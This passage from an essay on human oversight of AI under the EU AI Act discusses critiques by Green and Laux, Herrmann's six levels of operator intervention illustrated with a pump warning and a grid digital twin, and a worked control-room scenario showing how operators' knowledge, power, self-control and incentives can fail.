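One reply to Green is that the AI Act requires risk management, accuracy and robustness as well as human oversight, and Article 14 is aimed in particular at the risks that remain. Another is that the evidence varies with the task. The circuit-board inspectors at Siemens, for example, caught nearly all of their software's few errors. Green's cases are also government decisions about people. It may take years to find out whether such a decision was right, if anyone ever does, while a grid operator can often check a prediction against a meter within the hour.

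In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to account for this, for example by having overseers decide collectively and justify their decisions. This moves towards Green's remedy, which would require a public agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and the evidence.

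A grid company could produce such evidence in a simulator. Suppose operators see 40 wrong recommendations mixed in with many sound ones, and stop 14 (35 per cent) of the wrong ones. If the real twin makes five wrong recommendations in every 1,000, the approval step would cut the number of wrong actions from five to about three. That reduction is useful, but the company could not present approval as the main protection against a blackout. For that, it would need a more accurate twin or automatic limits on what anyone can switch.

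### Between approval and the stop button

Operators can have more or less power to intervene, and many systems offer only approval, rejection and a stop button. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes six levels of intervention, ordered by how much planning they require. At every level, the change is temporary and the system stays active in the background, ready to resume.

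Herrmann's main industrial example is a warning that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates too much. The plant operator can ignore the warning, keep a spare pump ready and see whether the prediction comes true. Or the operator can raise the warning threshold and check whether it would still have caught past failures. The pump entries at levels 1, 3 and 4 in the table come from this example, and the other entries extend the idea.

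| Level | What the operator does | Pump warning | Grid twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the output for now | Ignores the warning, with a spare ready | Declines the switching and waits for the next forecast |
| 2 | Changes this decision | Postpones the replacement to Saturday | Moves line C half an hour later |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for this case | Raises the warning threshold | Marks a line as out of service and reruns the forecast |
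| 4 | Makes a change to learn from its effects | Tests the new threshold on past failures | Compares forecasts with and without a doubtful meter |
| 5 | Changes how the system treats future cases | Uses the higher threshold during next week's cleaning | Bars a sticking switch until its repair on Friday |
| 6 | Allows for effects on connected processes | Delays the work without disrupting other repairs | Agrees the new layout with a neighbouring grid company |

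The level 4 test is a good example of an explanation that operators make for themselves. Suppose the old threshold correctly warned of ten failures last year and raised 20 false alarms. The higher threshold would have raised only six false alarms, but warned of only seven of the failures. The operator can weigh 14 fewer needless inspections against three more missed failures, which is more useful than knowing which sensor contributed most to today's warning.

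Operators need different information at each level. To ignore a warning, the operator has to know what happens if the warning is right. To change a threshold, the operator must understand what it controls. Herrmann also wants the display to help people see whether a weakness lies in what the system senses, how it interprets the data or how it acts. The operator should always be able to see who is in control and when the intervention will end.

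The time limit helps because people who turn a system off often forget to turn it back on. In Herrmann's example, truck drivers do this with an automatic braking system that reacts to cars joining the motorway. A timed interruption would end by itself. It might also have helped on the day of the 2003 blackout, when an analyst at the regional grid overseer went to lunch without turning the state estimator's automatic schedule back on.

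But an automatic return can also bring back an error. If an operator marks a line as out of service for two hours and the repair takes three, the twin will treat the line as in service for the last hour of the repair. A factual correction should last until someone confirms that the fact has changed, while a pause in an automatic function can often safely run on a timer.

No company has yet built a complete interface of this kind, according to Herrmann, so nobody has tested one. The order of the levels comes from a theory of how people plan their actions, and experienced operators might find some of the higher levels easy. Choosing between extra options also takes time, which would matter more in a control room than in pump maintenance.

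### The grid operator at 17:20

The recommendation to move line C is a test case for the four conditions. Suppose the twin's map shows line D in service when it is actually out. The twin calculates as if line D will carry some of the power, so it predicts that after the switching, line A would be at 92 per cent if line B failed. The actual figure would be 109 per cent. The only other remedy is to reduce output at a power station, which takes 25 minutes and so must begin by 17:35.

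At 17:20 the operator reads that moving line C cuts the load on line A by 12 percentage points and costs nothing, while using the power station would cost €40,000. This contrastive explanation is clear and accurately describes how the twin reached its recommendation, but it makes the mistake more convincing. The operator would learn more from a single residual showing that the meter on line D reads 0 megawatts while the model predicts 140. A call to the substation could then settle whether the line or the meter has failed. So even a good explanation may leave the operator without the necessary *knowledge* if it covers only the recommendation.

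Suppose the display does show the residual, but the call to the substation ends at 17:45. The operator now understands the problem but no longer has the *power* to solve it by reducing the power station's output, because the station can't respond by 18:00. The only option left is to cut off customers if line B fails. A better explanation would not recover the lost ten minutes. An earlier warning might have saved them, as would a rule that the power station starts to reduce its output while the operator checks.

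*Self-control* may fail too. An operator facing the twelfth approval request in an hour, during a storm and near the end of a night shift, may have doubts about line D but approve anyway because there is no time to pursue them. More text on the screen adds to the load. Fewer requests, a second operator or a shorter shift would help more.

*Fitting intentions* depend largely on the company. If managers judge operators by the cost of congestion, each refusal counts against the operator, and this one costs €40,000. Herrmann observes that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's output only if their organisation protects or encourages such decisions. Article 26 requires the company to give overseers authority, but an operator who had to justify the last three refusals to a manager may not use it. The company could stop counting the cost of well-founded refusals against its operators,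 even when a refusal turns out to have been unnecessary.
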